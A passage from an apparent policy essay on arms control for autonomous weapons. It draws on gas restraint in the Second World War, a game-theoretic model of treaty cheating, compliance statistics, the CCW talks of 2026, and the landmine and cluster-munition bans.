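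The treaties that later banned germ and chemical weapons altogether took the opposite approach. Their members promise "never under any circumstances" to use them, whatever an enemy does, and most governments have withdrawn their reservations to the Protocol to avoid contradicting this promise. This was part of a wider change that Peeler describes in *The Persistence of Reciprocity in International Humanitarian Law*. After the Second World War, diplomats removed open forms of reciprocity from the laws of war, including a clause that made a treaty apply only if every country in the war had joined it.

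Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can't easily answer gas with gas, because they have destroyed their stocks. Under a ban on autonomous weapons, a country could still answer a breach in kind if it kept its remotely operated drones, because it could soon convert many of them. The treaty's drafters could do little to prevent this, even if they made it illegal.

### Gas between enemies who could answer it

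In the Second World War, no major power used gas in battle against another that could readily retaliate, although the major powers had gas and expected to need it. Britain had issued millions of gas masks to civilians before the fighting began. War History Online's *Why Wasn't Poison Gas Used In WWII?* quotes President Roosevelt's promise in June 1943 that the United States would not use gas weapons "unless they are first used by our enemies". A year earlier, Churchill had announced that Britain would treat a gas attack on Soviet troops as an attack on its own.

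Legal obligation can't explain all of this restraint. Neither the United States nor Japan had ratified the Geneva Protocol during World War II, and American forces didn't use gas even against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels, where it would probably have worked well.

Germany produced about 12,000 tonnes of nerve agents, which are far deadlier than mustard gas, and senior officers pressed Hitler to use them, according to *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas but Hitler Was Afraid to Use It*. In May 1943 the chemist Otto Ambros, who oversaw production, reportedly told Hitler that the Allies probably knew about nerve agents too and could make them in larger quantities. He was wrong, since the Allies had none. A German attack would still have brought severe retaliation, because the Allies had large stocks of older gases and many more bombers to deliver them. But the episode shows that restraint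 depends on what a government believes about its enemy. A country that had really given up autonomous weapons might be safer if its rivals thought it could restore them within a week.

In July 1944, with German flying bombs hitting London, Churchill asked his military chiefs for a "cold-blooded calculation" of whether Britain would gain from using gas first. They advised against it, partly because Germany would retaliate and partly because gas would slow the Allied armies in Normandy. This is better evidence for reciprocity than the mere absence of gas attacks, because a government that was willing to break the rule decided that the disadvantages would be too great.

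Restraint had causes besides fear of retaliation. Germany won its early campaigns quickly without gas, was short of raw materials, and didn't have its newest agents ready when the war began. Gas could also blow back on the troops who released it. Even EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's history of Allied gas policy, says only that the Axis powers were "presumably deterred", although Italy and Japan had used gas on Ethiopians and Chinese who could not retaliate with gas.

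The last months of the Second World War are the hardest to explain by reciprocity, because by April 1945 Hitler's government had almost nothing left to lose and the threat of retaliation should have stopped working. Germany may not have used gas then because it no longer had the aircraft and transport for a large attack. Hitler also couldn't have carried one out alone, and the officers and officials he needed could still hope to survive the war.

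### When cheating pays

Coe and Vaynman turned this kind of reasoning into a mathematical model. Two states have a dispute, and one of them could secretly build a weapon that would strengthen its position. Its rival can fight, build weapons of its own, or offer better terms in return for restraint. If the rival relies only on satellites, spies and other national means of observation, Coe and Vaynman call the agreement a closed deal. They show that such a deal is possible only if

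δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG.

The model divides time into short periods. The letters stand for:

- **δ**, the weight on the future. At 0.95, a benefit in the next period is worth 95 per cent as much as the same benefit now.
- **λ**, the chance that one period of cheating produces the weapon.
- **τ**, the chance that the rival detects a period of cheating that hasn't yet produced it.
- **S**, the value the deal saves by sparing both sides an arms race or a war.
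- **k**, the cost of one period of cheating.
- **G**, how much better off the cheater is with the weapon than if it is caught without it. The paper writes this as a difference, W minus V.

The right side of the formula is a cheater's expected gain. The cheater pays k now and has a chance λ of gaining G in the next period. The left side is its expected loss. S is the most that the rival can offer as a reward for restraint. The cheater loses S if the weapon works, because the rival then finds out and the deal ends, or if the weapon doesn't work yet but the rival detects the attempt. The deal can hold if the expected loss is at least as large as the expected gain.

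Suppose that δ is 0.95, λ is 0.2, S is 2, k is 0.05 and G is 4. These values are invented, and their units are arbitrary. The expected gain is

−0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.71,

and the expected loss is

0.95 × (0.2 + 0.8τ) × 2 = 0.38 + 1.52τ.

The loss matches the gain when τ is 0.33 ÷ 1.52, or about 0.22. The rival therefore needs a 22 per cent chance of detecting each period of cheating.

A 22 per cent chance per period of catching a cheater that has not yet succeeded can be enough to deter cheating. A cheater that succeeds gains 4 but loses the 2 that the deal was worth, for a net gain of 2. If it is caught, it loses 2. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if success is somewhat more likely than getting caught. In each period, the chance of success is 20 per cent, and the chance of failing and being caught is 0.8 × 0.22, or nearly 18 per cent. The small cost of the attempt cancels out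 this advantage, so a deal can hold even if a determined cheater would get the weapon about half the time.

Changing the values shows what makes such a deal easier or harder to keep.

| Situation | λ | G | S | Detection needed in each period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.2 | 4 | 2 | 22 per cent |
| Faster breakout | 0.4 | 4 | 2 | 62 per cent |
| Weapon of less use to its owner | 0.2 | 2 | 2 | None |
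| Deal that saves less | 0.2 | 4 | 1 | 68 per cent |

**Starting values.** An uncrewed fighter jet might be a weapon of this kind, because it needs years of development and test flights. Satellites and spies could well give a 22 per cent chance of detection in each period, if they can also reveal whether software or a distant pilot chooses the jet's targets.

Small attack drones are closer to the case of faster breakout, since an army that already has them only needs to change their software. The rival would have to detect 62 per cent of attempts, and satellites can't detect a software update. An informer might report one, but a government can't count on having an informer in the right office.

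When a weapon is less useful and G is only 2, a successful cheater gains no more than it loses by ending the deal, so it has no reason to cheat. The rule against blinding lasers may work this way. Drafters can lower G for autonomous weapons by permitting good substitutes. If armies may keep terminal guidance and automatic missile defences, a secret programme adds less. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear bombs needs less monitoring than a total ban, because an extra bomb matters less to a country that already has a hundred.

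The saving from a deal, S, depends heavily on how badly governments want to avoid an arms race. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that leaders in Washington, Moscow and Beijing have shown little interest in nuclear arms control partly because they don't think failing to agree will hurt them much. If leaders feel the same way about autonomous weapons, S is small and a deal needs much better detection. The Pentagon's budget request for autonomous warfare suggests that the savings could be large, but a government that expects to win the race won't regard all of that money as wasted.

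Fast breakout is less alarming than it looks in the table if both sides can do it. If a cheater can convert its drones in a week and its rival can do the same a week later, the cheater has the advantage for only a week, so G falls. With λ at 0.4 and G at 2, the deal again needs no detection. London and Berlin escaped gas attacks for roughly this reason. The argument fails if the cheater can make a lasting gain in that week, such as capturing a capital city or destroying the other side's air force. Estonia has more reason to worry about this than the United States does.

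### When nobody notices that cheating has succeeded

The calculation relies on Coe and Vaynman's assumption that both sides know at once when cheating has produced the weapon, which is doubtful for software. They justify the assumption in a footnote by arguing that a newly armed state wants to reveal its power to get concessions. That is reasonable for nuclear weapons, since a country that tests a bomb can expect others to treat it more carefully.

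A government with secret autonomous drones has less reason to reveal them, because a rival that knows about them can prepare decoys and load similar software onto its own drones. The cheater might prefer to say nothing, keep the benefits of the treaty, and save the drones for the first day of a war.

Coe and Vaynman don't calculate this case, but their formula is easy to adapt. Suppose that a successful cheater loses the benefits of the deal only if the rival detects the programme, just like an unsuccessful one, and still gets the full value of the weapon. Success no longer gives the cheater away, so the condition becomes

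δτS ≥ −k + δλG.

| Situation | Detection needed if success becomes known at once | Detection needed if success can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 22 per cent | 37 per cent |
| Faster breakout | 62 per cent | 77 per cent |
| Weapon of less use to its owner | None | 17 per cent |
| Faster breakout and less use | None | 37 per cent |

The change matters most for deals that seemed to need no detection. Those deals held only because a country that cheated successfully automatically lost the deal's benefits. If a country can hide that success, its rival has to keep watching for cheating, even when the weapon has only modest value.

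The higher figures are a worst case, because a cheater can't keep both benefits for long. Once it uses the drones in a war, the deal is over. A secret weapon also doesn't deter anyone or win concessions, and an army that hides its autonomous drones even from most of its own officers can't train with them properly. The true requirement probably lies between the two columns.

False alarms can also undermine a deal. The model assumes that a state that complies never appears to be cheating. Coe and Vaynman write that a modest chance of false alarms wouldn't change their results qualitatively, but that a deal gets harder to sustain as the chance rises, since a state has less reason to comply if it may be punished anyway. In December 1943, German bombers sank an American ship in the Italian port of Bari. The ship was secretly carrying 2,000 mustard-gas bombs for retaliation if Germany used gas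 first. The gas injured hundreds of people, and the Allies couldn't rule out a German gas attack until an army doctor traced the gas to American bomb casings. Drones would often cause similar confusion, because a remotely controlled drone that loses its link and hits the wrong lorry looks much like an autonomous drone that chose the lorry itself.

### How armies have treated the rules of war

James Morrow, working with the political scientist Hyeran Jo and a team of assistants, tested whether reciprocity works in war by examining wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. They split each war into pairs of enemies that actually fought each other, and judged how each side treated the other on nine subjects, including prisoners, civilians, bombing, conduct at sea, and chemical and biological weapons. They rated how serious and frequent the violations were,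 then sorted the results into four levels, from full compliance to none.

Of the 947 cases with usable evidence, excluding declarations of war, 41 per cent showed full compliance and another 32 per cent only minor or infrequent violations. Serious violations were common in 21 per cent, and in the remaining 6 per cent a side more or less ignored the rule.

Enemies tended to behave alike. In about 93 per cent of pairs, the two sides were no more than one level apart. After one side's first violation, the chance that the other would commit its own within five days was about five in six. Morrow cautions that the dates don't prove the second violation was a reprisal, and armies fighting in the same conditions may break the same rules for the same reasons. Still, this is the pattern we would expect from reciprocity.

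Rules on weapons had very different records.

| Subject | Pairs of enemies | At least one side broke the rule | Both sides broke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 102 | 23 | 9 |
| Bombing from the air | 80 | 60 | 27 |
| Conduct at sea, including submarine warfare | 50 | 38 | 16 |
| Prisoners of war | 85 | 79 | 62 |
| Treatment of civilians | 90 | 88 | 79 |

The rule against chemical and biological weapons has by far the best record, but the way Morrow and Jo counted makes it look better than it was. They recorded full compliance whenever historians reported no use of these weapons, and they assumed that every country could have obtained some. But for bombing, they left out countries without an air force. In many of the 79 pairs in which neither side used gas or germs, the countries may not have had any to use.

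Morrow's explanation for the differences is still persuasive. A soldier can shoot a prisoner without permission, but can't use gas unless commanders hand it out. When individual soldiers break the rule, the other side can't easily tell whether the enemy government has abandoned it, and a few murders can start a cycle of revenge that neither government wanted. Gas attacks leave less doubt about who is responsible.

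Violations of a treaty on autonomous weapons could resemble either the use of gas or the mistreatment of prisoners. If only a central office can load target-selection software, using it would normally be a government decision. If any drone crew can download the software or switch it on, crews will be able to break the treaty without their government's approval, which is how so many rules on prisoners have failed. The second situation is quite likely, since many units in Ukraine modify drones in their own workshops. Governments that want a ban to last would have to control their own crews as well as deter their enemies.

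Violations tend to come early in a war. Morrow estimates that the daily risk of a first violation falls by more than half within the first month. Governments that see an advantage in breaking a rule mostly break it at once, which fits the worry that they might hide drones to use on the first day of a war.

It is less clear how much treaties themselves contribute. For bombing, conduct at sea, truces, and chemical and biological weapons, both sides complied fully in 57 per cent of pairs in which both had ratified the latest treaty, but in only 37 per cent of the 119 pairs in which neither had. However, 80 of those 119 pairs concern bombing, on which no treaty has ever come into force. Without them, both sides complied fully in 24 of the remaining 39 pairs, or 62 per cent, slightly more often than when both had ratified a treaty.

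Morrow's fuller statistical analysis, which accounts for differences between subjects, finds that joint ratification makes each side's behaviour depend more closely on the other's and modestly raises the chance of full compliance. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) adds that democracies that ratify a treaty are more likely to follow it, while ratification makes no such difference for other governments. If this is right, Ukraine could infer very little from Russia's signature on a ban and would have to rely on its own ability to retaliate.

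### Would they have done it anyway?

Tallies of compliance can mislead because states choose which treaties to sign, and may choose ones that ask little of them. In the 1990s a group of scholars argued that punishment isn't very important, since states usually keep their treaties even though violations are rarely punished. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but thought the conclusion didn't follow, because the treaties might have been easy to keep.

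They compare this to a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the local orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the wrong notes, and finds hardly any in either. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

On this view, the important feature of a treaty is its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. States can gain more by cheating on deeper treaties, so those treaties need harsher punishments. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries whose tariffs both start at 100 per cent. The threat of two periods of renewed high tariffs is enough to support a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of never cooperating again can't support a cut of more than about 37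 per cent.

Several famous arms treaties required little change from their members. The 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on offensive missiles largely froze land-based launchers at the number each side already had or was building. Their next agreement, signed in 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington treaty on battleships required more, and its members cheated more. Downs and colleagues report that one Japanese cruiser exceeded its declared size by 20 per cent, and that two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit.

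Two treaties from the end of the Cold War seem to show that states will agree to deep cuts with little provision for punishment. The INF Treaty of 1987 abolished a whole class of missiles, and START I cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear warheads by about 40 per cent. Downs and colleagues concede that both treaties look like deep cuts, but doubt that they prove much, because the Soviet Union was falling apart and might have cut its forces anyway. That objection is reasonable for START I, which the two governments signed five months before the Soviet Union ceased to exist. It is less convincing for the INF Treaty, because hardly anyone in 1987 expected the country to collapse.

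A treaty can also matter even when it requires only what states would like to do anyway. Two governments may both prefer a war without gas, provided that the enemy doesn't use it either, so each needs to know what the other intends. Morrow argues that ratification provides this knowledge by publicly establishing which rule both sides should expect and what will count as breaking it. Such a treaty doesn't change what either government wants, but it can prevent a war in which both use gas because each expected the other to. It works only where both sides already prefer mutual restraint.

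Both replies are partly right about gas. Churchill's request in 1944 shows that restraint sometimes required a government to give up something it wanted, so the rule wasn't entirely shallow. But his advisers were worried about German gas rather than the Geneva Protocol, and the Americans and Japanese followed the same rule without having ratified the Protocol.

The objection is more damaging to a weak treaty on autonomous weapons. If governments adopted the September 2026 text unchanged as a treaty, nearly all of them would probably comply, because it forbids little that was legal before. Their compliance would be almost no evidence of whether they would obey a ban on drones that hunt for lorries by themselves. A better test would be to compare what armies planned to buy before signing with what they bought afterwards. Outsiders could attempt this for American forces, because the United States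 has published some of its plans, but for Russia and China they would have to rely heavily on intelligence.

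## Choosing the forum and the states that must join

The main makers of autonomous weapons are among the countries least willing to sign a treaty, and until they sign one, nobody can compare what their armies bought before and after. Supporters of a ban can keep talking in a forum where those countries take part and each can block a decision, or they can negotiate elsewhere without them. Talks that need everyone's consent tend to be slow and produce weak rules. Negotiating elsewhere can produce strict rules in a year or two, but the countries with the most weapons may ignore them.

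### The CCW talks since 2014

The CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. Those parties include the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine. The CCW is a general convention with separate protocols on particular weapons, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it.

Governments began meeting informally in 2014 and agreed at the end of 2016 to set up a formal expert group. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. Many states wanted to start negotiating a treaty in December 2021, but Russia, India and the United States were among those that refused. In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). Diplomats call any agreed document an instrument,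 so the phrase could mean anything from a treaty to a non-binding statement of intentions.

Support for going further grew quickly after that. In September 2025, 42 states called the group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (Automated Decision Research, 2026).

The CCW's record gave them little encouragement. It has passed no new laws regulating weapons in 30 years, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). That slightly understates its record, because in 2003 the parties adopted a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions after a war. But they haven't restricted the use of any type of weapon since they tightened the rules on mines in 1996.

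### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties hold a Review Conference every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. A month earlier, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding protocol within a year, according to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). On 22 October, 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Britain did not join them. The next day Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair one of the conference's main committees, proposed a slower timetable (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

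In a paper of 4 November, the United States argued that a non-binding document would be best because governments could revise it as technology changed and apply it at once, without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use it well, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The point about ratification has some force, since the United States took 50 years to join the Geneva Protocol on gas. Russia said that existing law covers these weapons and cited an earlier paper in which it had argued for balancing humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, Jurist reports.

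| | What the expert group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six others | A binding protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A binding protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| Mandate the conference adopted | An "instrument" whose legal status is open | 2028 | 10 a year |

Schialer's plan had the backing of a clear majority early in the week, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and followed the wording as it changed:

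1. By Thursday evening, square brackets, which mark disputed wording, surrounded all the operative parts of the plan.
2. On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed negotiating a "framework protocol". Hardly anyone seemed to know what that was, because the CCW is itself a framework for protocols.
3. During the night, the treaty's supporters retreated to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
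4. At about two in the morning, the screen showed a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" and the prohibitions had gone.

The conference adopted the result that morning. Delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. The United States had worked to weaken the text earlier in the week, but in Løvold's account, only Russia was holding out in the last hours.

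The noun in the mandate probably matters more than the verb, though the change of verb attracted the most attention. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later it had a binding treaty. The cybercrime mandate named a convention, whereas the supporters of a protocol on autonomous weapons had given up the word "protocol" before the argument over "negotiate" was settled.

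A Japanese newspaper article, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), reports that the final document requires the expert group to write an instrument setting out how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states should put those laws into practice. The group will also consider whether those laws need developing. It meets on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and its chair reports on progress to the parties that November. In 2028 the group must recommend, also by consensus, what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

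The document also records that the parties at the conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and couldn't formally review how the convention was working.

### Failure or progress

The ICRC regretted that states had failed to agree to a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, told the Associated Press that states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Løvold concluded that states serious about the problem would have to go elsewhere. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to start by the end of 2026, and the conference failed to meet that goal.

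Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it an achievement but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. The new mandate does go further than the previous one, since it calls for a document rather than only elements of one. It also puts the question of a binding protocol on the agenda for 2028, whereas the United States had wanted to work on a non-binding text until 2031.

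The progress is real but small. Nothing obliges Russia or the United States to change position by 2028, and the next American president doesn't take office until January 2029. The best argument for the new mandate is that it keeps the major military powers working on the same text as everyone else, though this is worthwhile only if the text eventually forbids something.

### The General Assembly vote

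A majority is enough to pass a resolution in the UN General Assembly, though its resolutions on disarmament don't bind anyone. On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee, the First Committee, approved a resolution calling on the CCW's parties to move on to negotiating an instrument. According to 日本時事新聞, 163 countries voted for it, five voted against (the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus) and nine abstained, including China. Three of the most important makers of these weapons therefore opposed even a call for negotiations, and a fourth did not support it.

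The committee had passed resolutions on these weapons in each of the previous three years. United Nations records list the countries that voted against or abstained in 2023, and the later totals come from Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
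|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The vote totals have hardly changed since 2023, but some countries have changed their votes. That year the United States voted for the resolution, while India, Russia, Belarus, Mali and Niger voted against it. China, Israel, Iran and Türkiye were among those that abstained. The United States and Israel now oppose the resolution.

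Fewer states would probably join a treaty than the 163 that voted for more talks, because such a vote commits a government to very little. Stop Killer Robots itself counted only 98 states that supported a binding treaty or were open to one during the November conference. Resolutions also get less support when they deal more directly with weapons that governments rely on. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that in 2025 the committee passed a general resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, but one on the risks of AI in the command of nuclear weapons by only 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions.

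The UN General Assembly can adopt a treaty that has been blocked in a body that works by consensus. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the arms trade at a UN conference that worked this way. The treaty's supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same in 2028 if the expert group produces a strong text and one or two countries block it. This route would help them much less if the text had already been weakened to avoid a veto.

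### How governments banned landmines without the major powers

In May 1996 the CCW's parties finished two years of work on landmines by tightening some rules on their use. Many governments and campaigners had hoped for a ban. That October, Canada invited countries that shared this aim to a meeting in Ottawa, and 50 attended as full participants. On the last day the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the participants by asking them to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty.

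The Ottawa process differed from the CCW in several ways. Governments chose whether to join, and to take full part in the final negotiations they had to endorse a declaration supporting a complete ban. A country that wanted to keep its mines could observe but not block the negotiations. Austria wrote a first draft, so delegates started with a text instead of debating whether to have one. At the final conference in Oslo, in September 1997, delegates could settle any dispute by a two-thirds majority.

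The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of citizens' groups, attended the conference and could speak but not vote. Its members could also tell newspapers at home which government was asking for an exception. The United States asked for several, including one for Korea and a long delay before parts of the treaty took effect. A consensus rule would have forced the other governments to accept these requests or abandon the treaty. Without one, they refused, the United States withdrew its proposals, and the conference adopted the treaty after less than three weeks.

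Norway repeated the method with cluster munitions, which scatter dozens or hundreds of small bombs, some of which fail to explode at first and kill people later. In November 2006, a CCW Review Conference declined to negotiate a ban and offered further discussions. Norway immediately announced its own talks. In February 2007, 46 states meeting in Oslo promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008, and 107 states adopted one in Dublin in May 2008.

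In 2011 the CCW tried to agree its own protocol on cluster munitions. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel were willing to accept one that banned only older cluster munitions, but about 50 states blocked it because they thought it would make newer ones acceptable again. The CCW's consensus rule can therefore protect a strict ban as well as prevent one, and supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could use it to refuse a weak text in 2028.

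The major powers influenced the Oslo process even though they were left out of it. American allies insisted on a clause that lets members fight alongside countries that still use cluster munitions. The treaty also exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition is heavy enough, can disable itself, and is designed to detect and attack a single target. European armies have artillery shells of this type, which release two submunitions that scan the ground for vehicles as they fall. These shells are autonomous weapons by the definition used here, and negotiators exempted them partly because finding a target by sensor seemed more humane than scattering bombs at random.

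### What happened in countries that stayed out

More than 50 countries had made anti-personnel mines before the Ottawa treaty. By the early 2020s, only about a dozen still made them or reserved the right to. Legal trade in the mines nearly disappeared, and several countries outside the treaty, including Israel, Singapore and South Korea, stopped exporting them. More than a dozen governments were laying mines in the late 1990s, but for much of the 2010s monitors found new use by only a handful.

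The United States has never joined the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, but from 1991 until the 2020s its forces are known to have used only one anti-personnel mine, in Afghanistan in 2002. After Britain joined the cluster-munition treaty, the United States removed cluster munitions it had stored on British territory. In 2016 Textron, the last American company making cluster bombs, announced it would stop because orders had fallen and the political climate made it hard to get foreign sales approved. A few months earlier, the US government had held up deliveries to Saudi Arabia after reports of civilian deaths in Yemen.

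The treaties explain only part of this. The United States suspended its mine exports in 1992, four years before the Ottawa process started. American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan were also patrolling roads and villages, where a minefield would mostly have endangered them. Stigma did little to stop states outside the treaties when they badly wanted the weapons. Russia has laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine since 2022 and has fired cluster munitions throughout the war, and in 2023 the United States sent Ukraine cluster shells from its own stocks.

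Crootof argues that a ban can hardly be called successful if the countries that make and use the weapon stay out. The evidence on landmines supports this more than campaigners tend to admit. Most of the countries that stopped producing landmines did so by joining the treaty, so it included most of the makers, though not the largest. But Crootof's standard is too strict if it means that the treaty achieved nothing outside its membership. Exports fell because customers had promised not to buy, and a company without buyers has little reason to keep its production line.

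The major powers' behaviour in Geneva is some evidence that stigma matters. Russia and the United States could have let other states adopt a protocol and then declined to join it. They chose to stop the negotiations instead, presumably because they expected a treaty to cause them trouble even if they did not join.

### Would stigma work on autonomous weapons?

The pressure would come partly from customers. Israel and Türkiye sell drones and loitering munitions to dozens of countries, and they would lose some of those sales if 98 states promised not to buy autonomous ones. The promise would affect the United States, Russia and China much less, because their own armed forces are large enough to sustain production.

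Allies could also apply pressure. France, Germany and Italy called for negotiations in October, and a treaty might stop them from storing American autonomous weapons or helping to use them. They would very likely want an exception for joint operations like the one American allies won in Dublin.

The greatest difficulty is that stigma depends on people knowing which weapon did the harm. When a farmer steps on a mine years after a war, the cause is plain, and photographs of such victims did much to bring about the Ottawa treaty. But after a drone attack like the one in Libya, even investigators may not know whether a pilot or a computer chose the target. A country outside the treaty could claim a soldier was in control, and its customers and allies would have trouble disproving it.

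Resolving this would require records of attacks, which countries outside the treaty have no duty to keep. A ban might more easily stigmatize weapons that target people, because victims and witnesses can at least see who was hit.

Countries with dangerous neighbours also object to a treaty that those neighbours might not join. In a 2024 submission to the UN, Japan said it did not intend to develop lethal weapons with no human involvement, but it wanted effective rules instead of legally binding ones and thought it important that all countries with advanced technology take part. Its neighbours include Russia and North Korea, which voted against the October resolution, and China, which abstained. A treaty without them would restrain Japan without limiting the weapons it fears.

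Drafters could answer this objection by making the promise conditional, as the parties to the Geneva Protocol did when they agreed to be bound only towards one another. Japan could then give up autonomous weapons in any war with a fellow member but keep the right to use them against an outsider. The landmine and cluster-munition treaties rule this out, since both forbid reservations and ban the weapon under all circumstances. A conditional treaty would probably attract more members near Russia and China but stigmatize the weapon less, because its members would keep it and plan to use it.

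### A small agreement among the main producers

Five governments negotiated the Washington treaty on battleships, and it worked for a while because hardly any other country could build battleships. Governments could try a similar treaty among the largest makers of autonomous weapons. A few parties can bargain over exact numbers, watch one another closely and retaliate if one of them cheats. They also don't have to worry that the agreement binds only states that pose no threat.

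A deal between the United States, China and Russia would not work for long for small attack drones. It would leave out Israel, Türkiye, Iran and Ukraine, and any country with a few workshops could start making them too. If negotiators added every likely producer, the forum would soon be as large as the CCW. Delaying the treaty's start until all the important states had joined wouldn't solve the problem either. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests can't take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and 30 years later it still isn't in force.

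An agreement among a few countries suits larger weapons better, since few countries can build uncrewed fighter jets or warships. It also suits rules on how those weapons behave near a rival's forces. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships harassed each other at sea and sometimes collided. In 1972 the two navies agreed to keep a safe distance, to stop aiming guns and missiles at each other in mock attacks, and to meet every year to review complaints. Neither navy had to give up weapons, and the agreement didn't need inspectors. A similar agreement between the United States and China on armed autonomous boats would make an accidental battle less likely.

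The United States and China have taken one modest step in this direction. In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which required neither of them to give up anything he wanted.

### Declarations without legal force

In 2023 the United States published a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, and nearly 60 governments had endorsed it by late 2024. They promised, among other things, to review new weapons for legality, test them, train the people who use them, and make sure they can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Russia and China did not endorse it. The declaration bans nothing, and the Pentagon's own directive already required most of what it asks of the United States.

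A separate series of summits on military AI has lost support, even though its statements are voluntary. China and the United States both supported the first statement, in The Hague in 2023. China declined to endorse the second, in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed, and neither China nor the United States did.

A declaration is useful if it gets armies to adopt habits that a later treaty could rely on, such as recording attacks. The United States argues for a flexible document, which governments could revise quickly, but that flexibility would also let them abandon their promises quickly.

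Promises that aren't legally binding can still change a great deal. In September 1991 President George H.W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw nearly all of its short-range nuclear weapons from ships and from bases abroad, and challenged the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. The two leaders took thousands of warheads out of service without a treaty, a conference or a vote. Both had their own reasons, since the Cold War was ending and the Soviet Union was close to losing control of some of its bases. Neither government could check the other's cuts, and American officials later accused Russia of not completing its share.

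## Responding to violations and withdrawals

American officials who thought Moscow had not finished the nuclear cuts it announced in 1991 could do little except complain, because neither side had signed anything. A treaty gives the other parties firmer grounds to respond, but they still have to act. If one party cheats and little happens, the others may conclude that the rule is optional. A treaty can also fail without cheating, when a party's needs change and it lawfully withdraws.

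### Syria's chemical weapons

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin landed in Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus, and killed about 1,400 people. The United States threatened air strikes. To avoid them, Bashar al-Assad's government accepted a Russian-American plan to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect for Syria that October. Syria declared 26 sites and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. By the following summer, ships had removed the declared chemicals that had to leave Syria, and other members of the convention have since destroyed them.

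Syria had not declared everything. The OPCW (2026) reports that its inspectors listed 26 problems with the declaration and had resolved only seven by early 2026. The remaining 19 involved possible large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents. Syrian forces also kept using gas. They dropped chlorine from helicopters, and in April 2017 they attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin.

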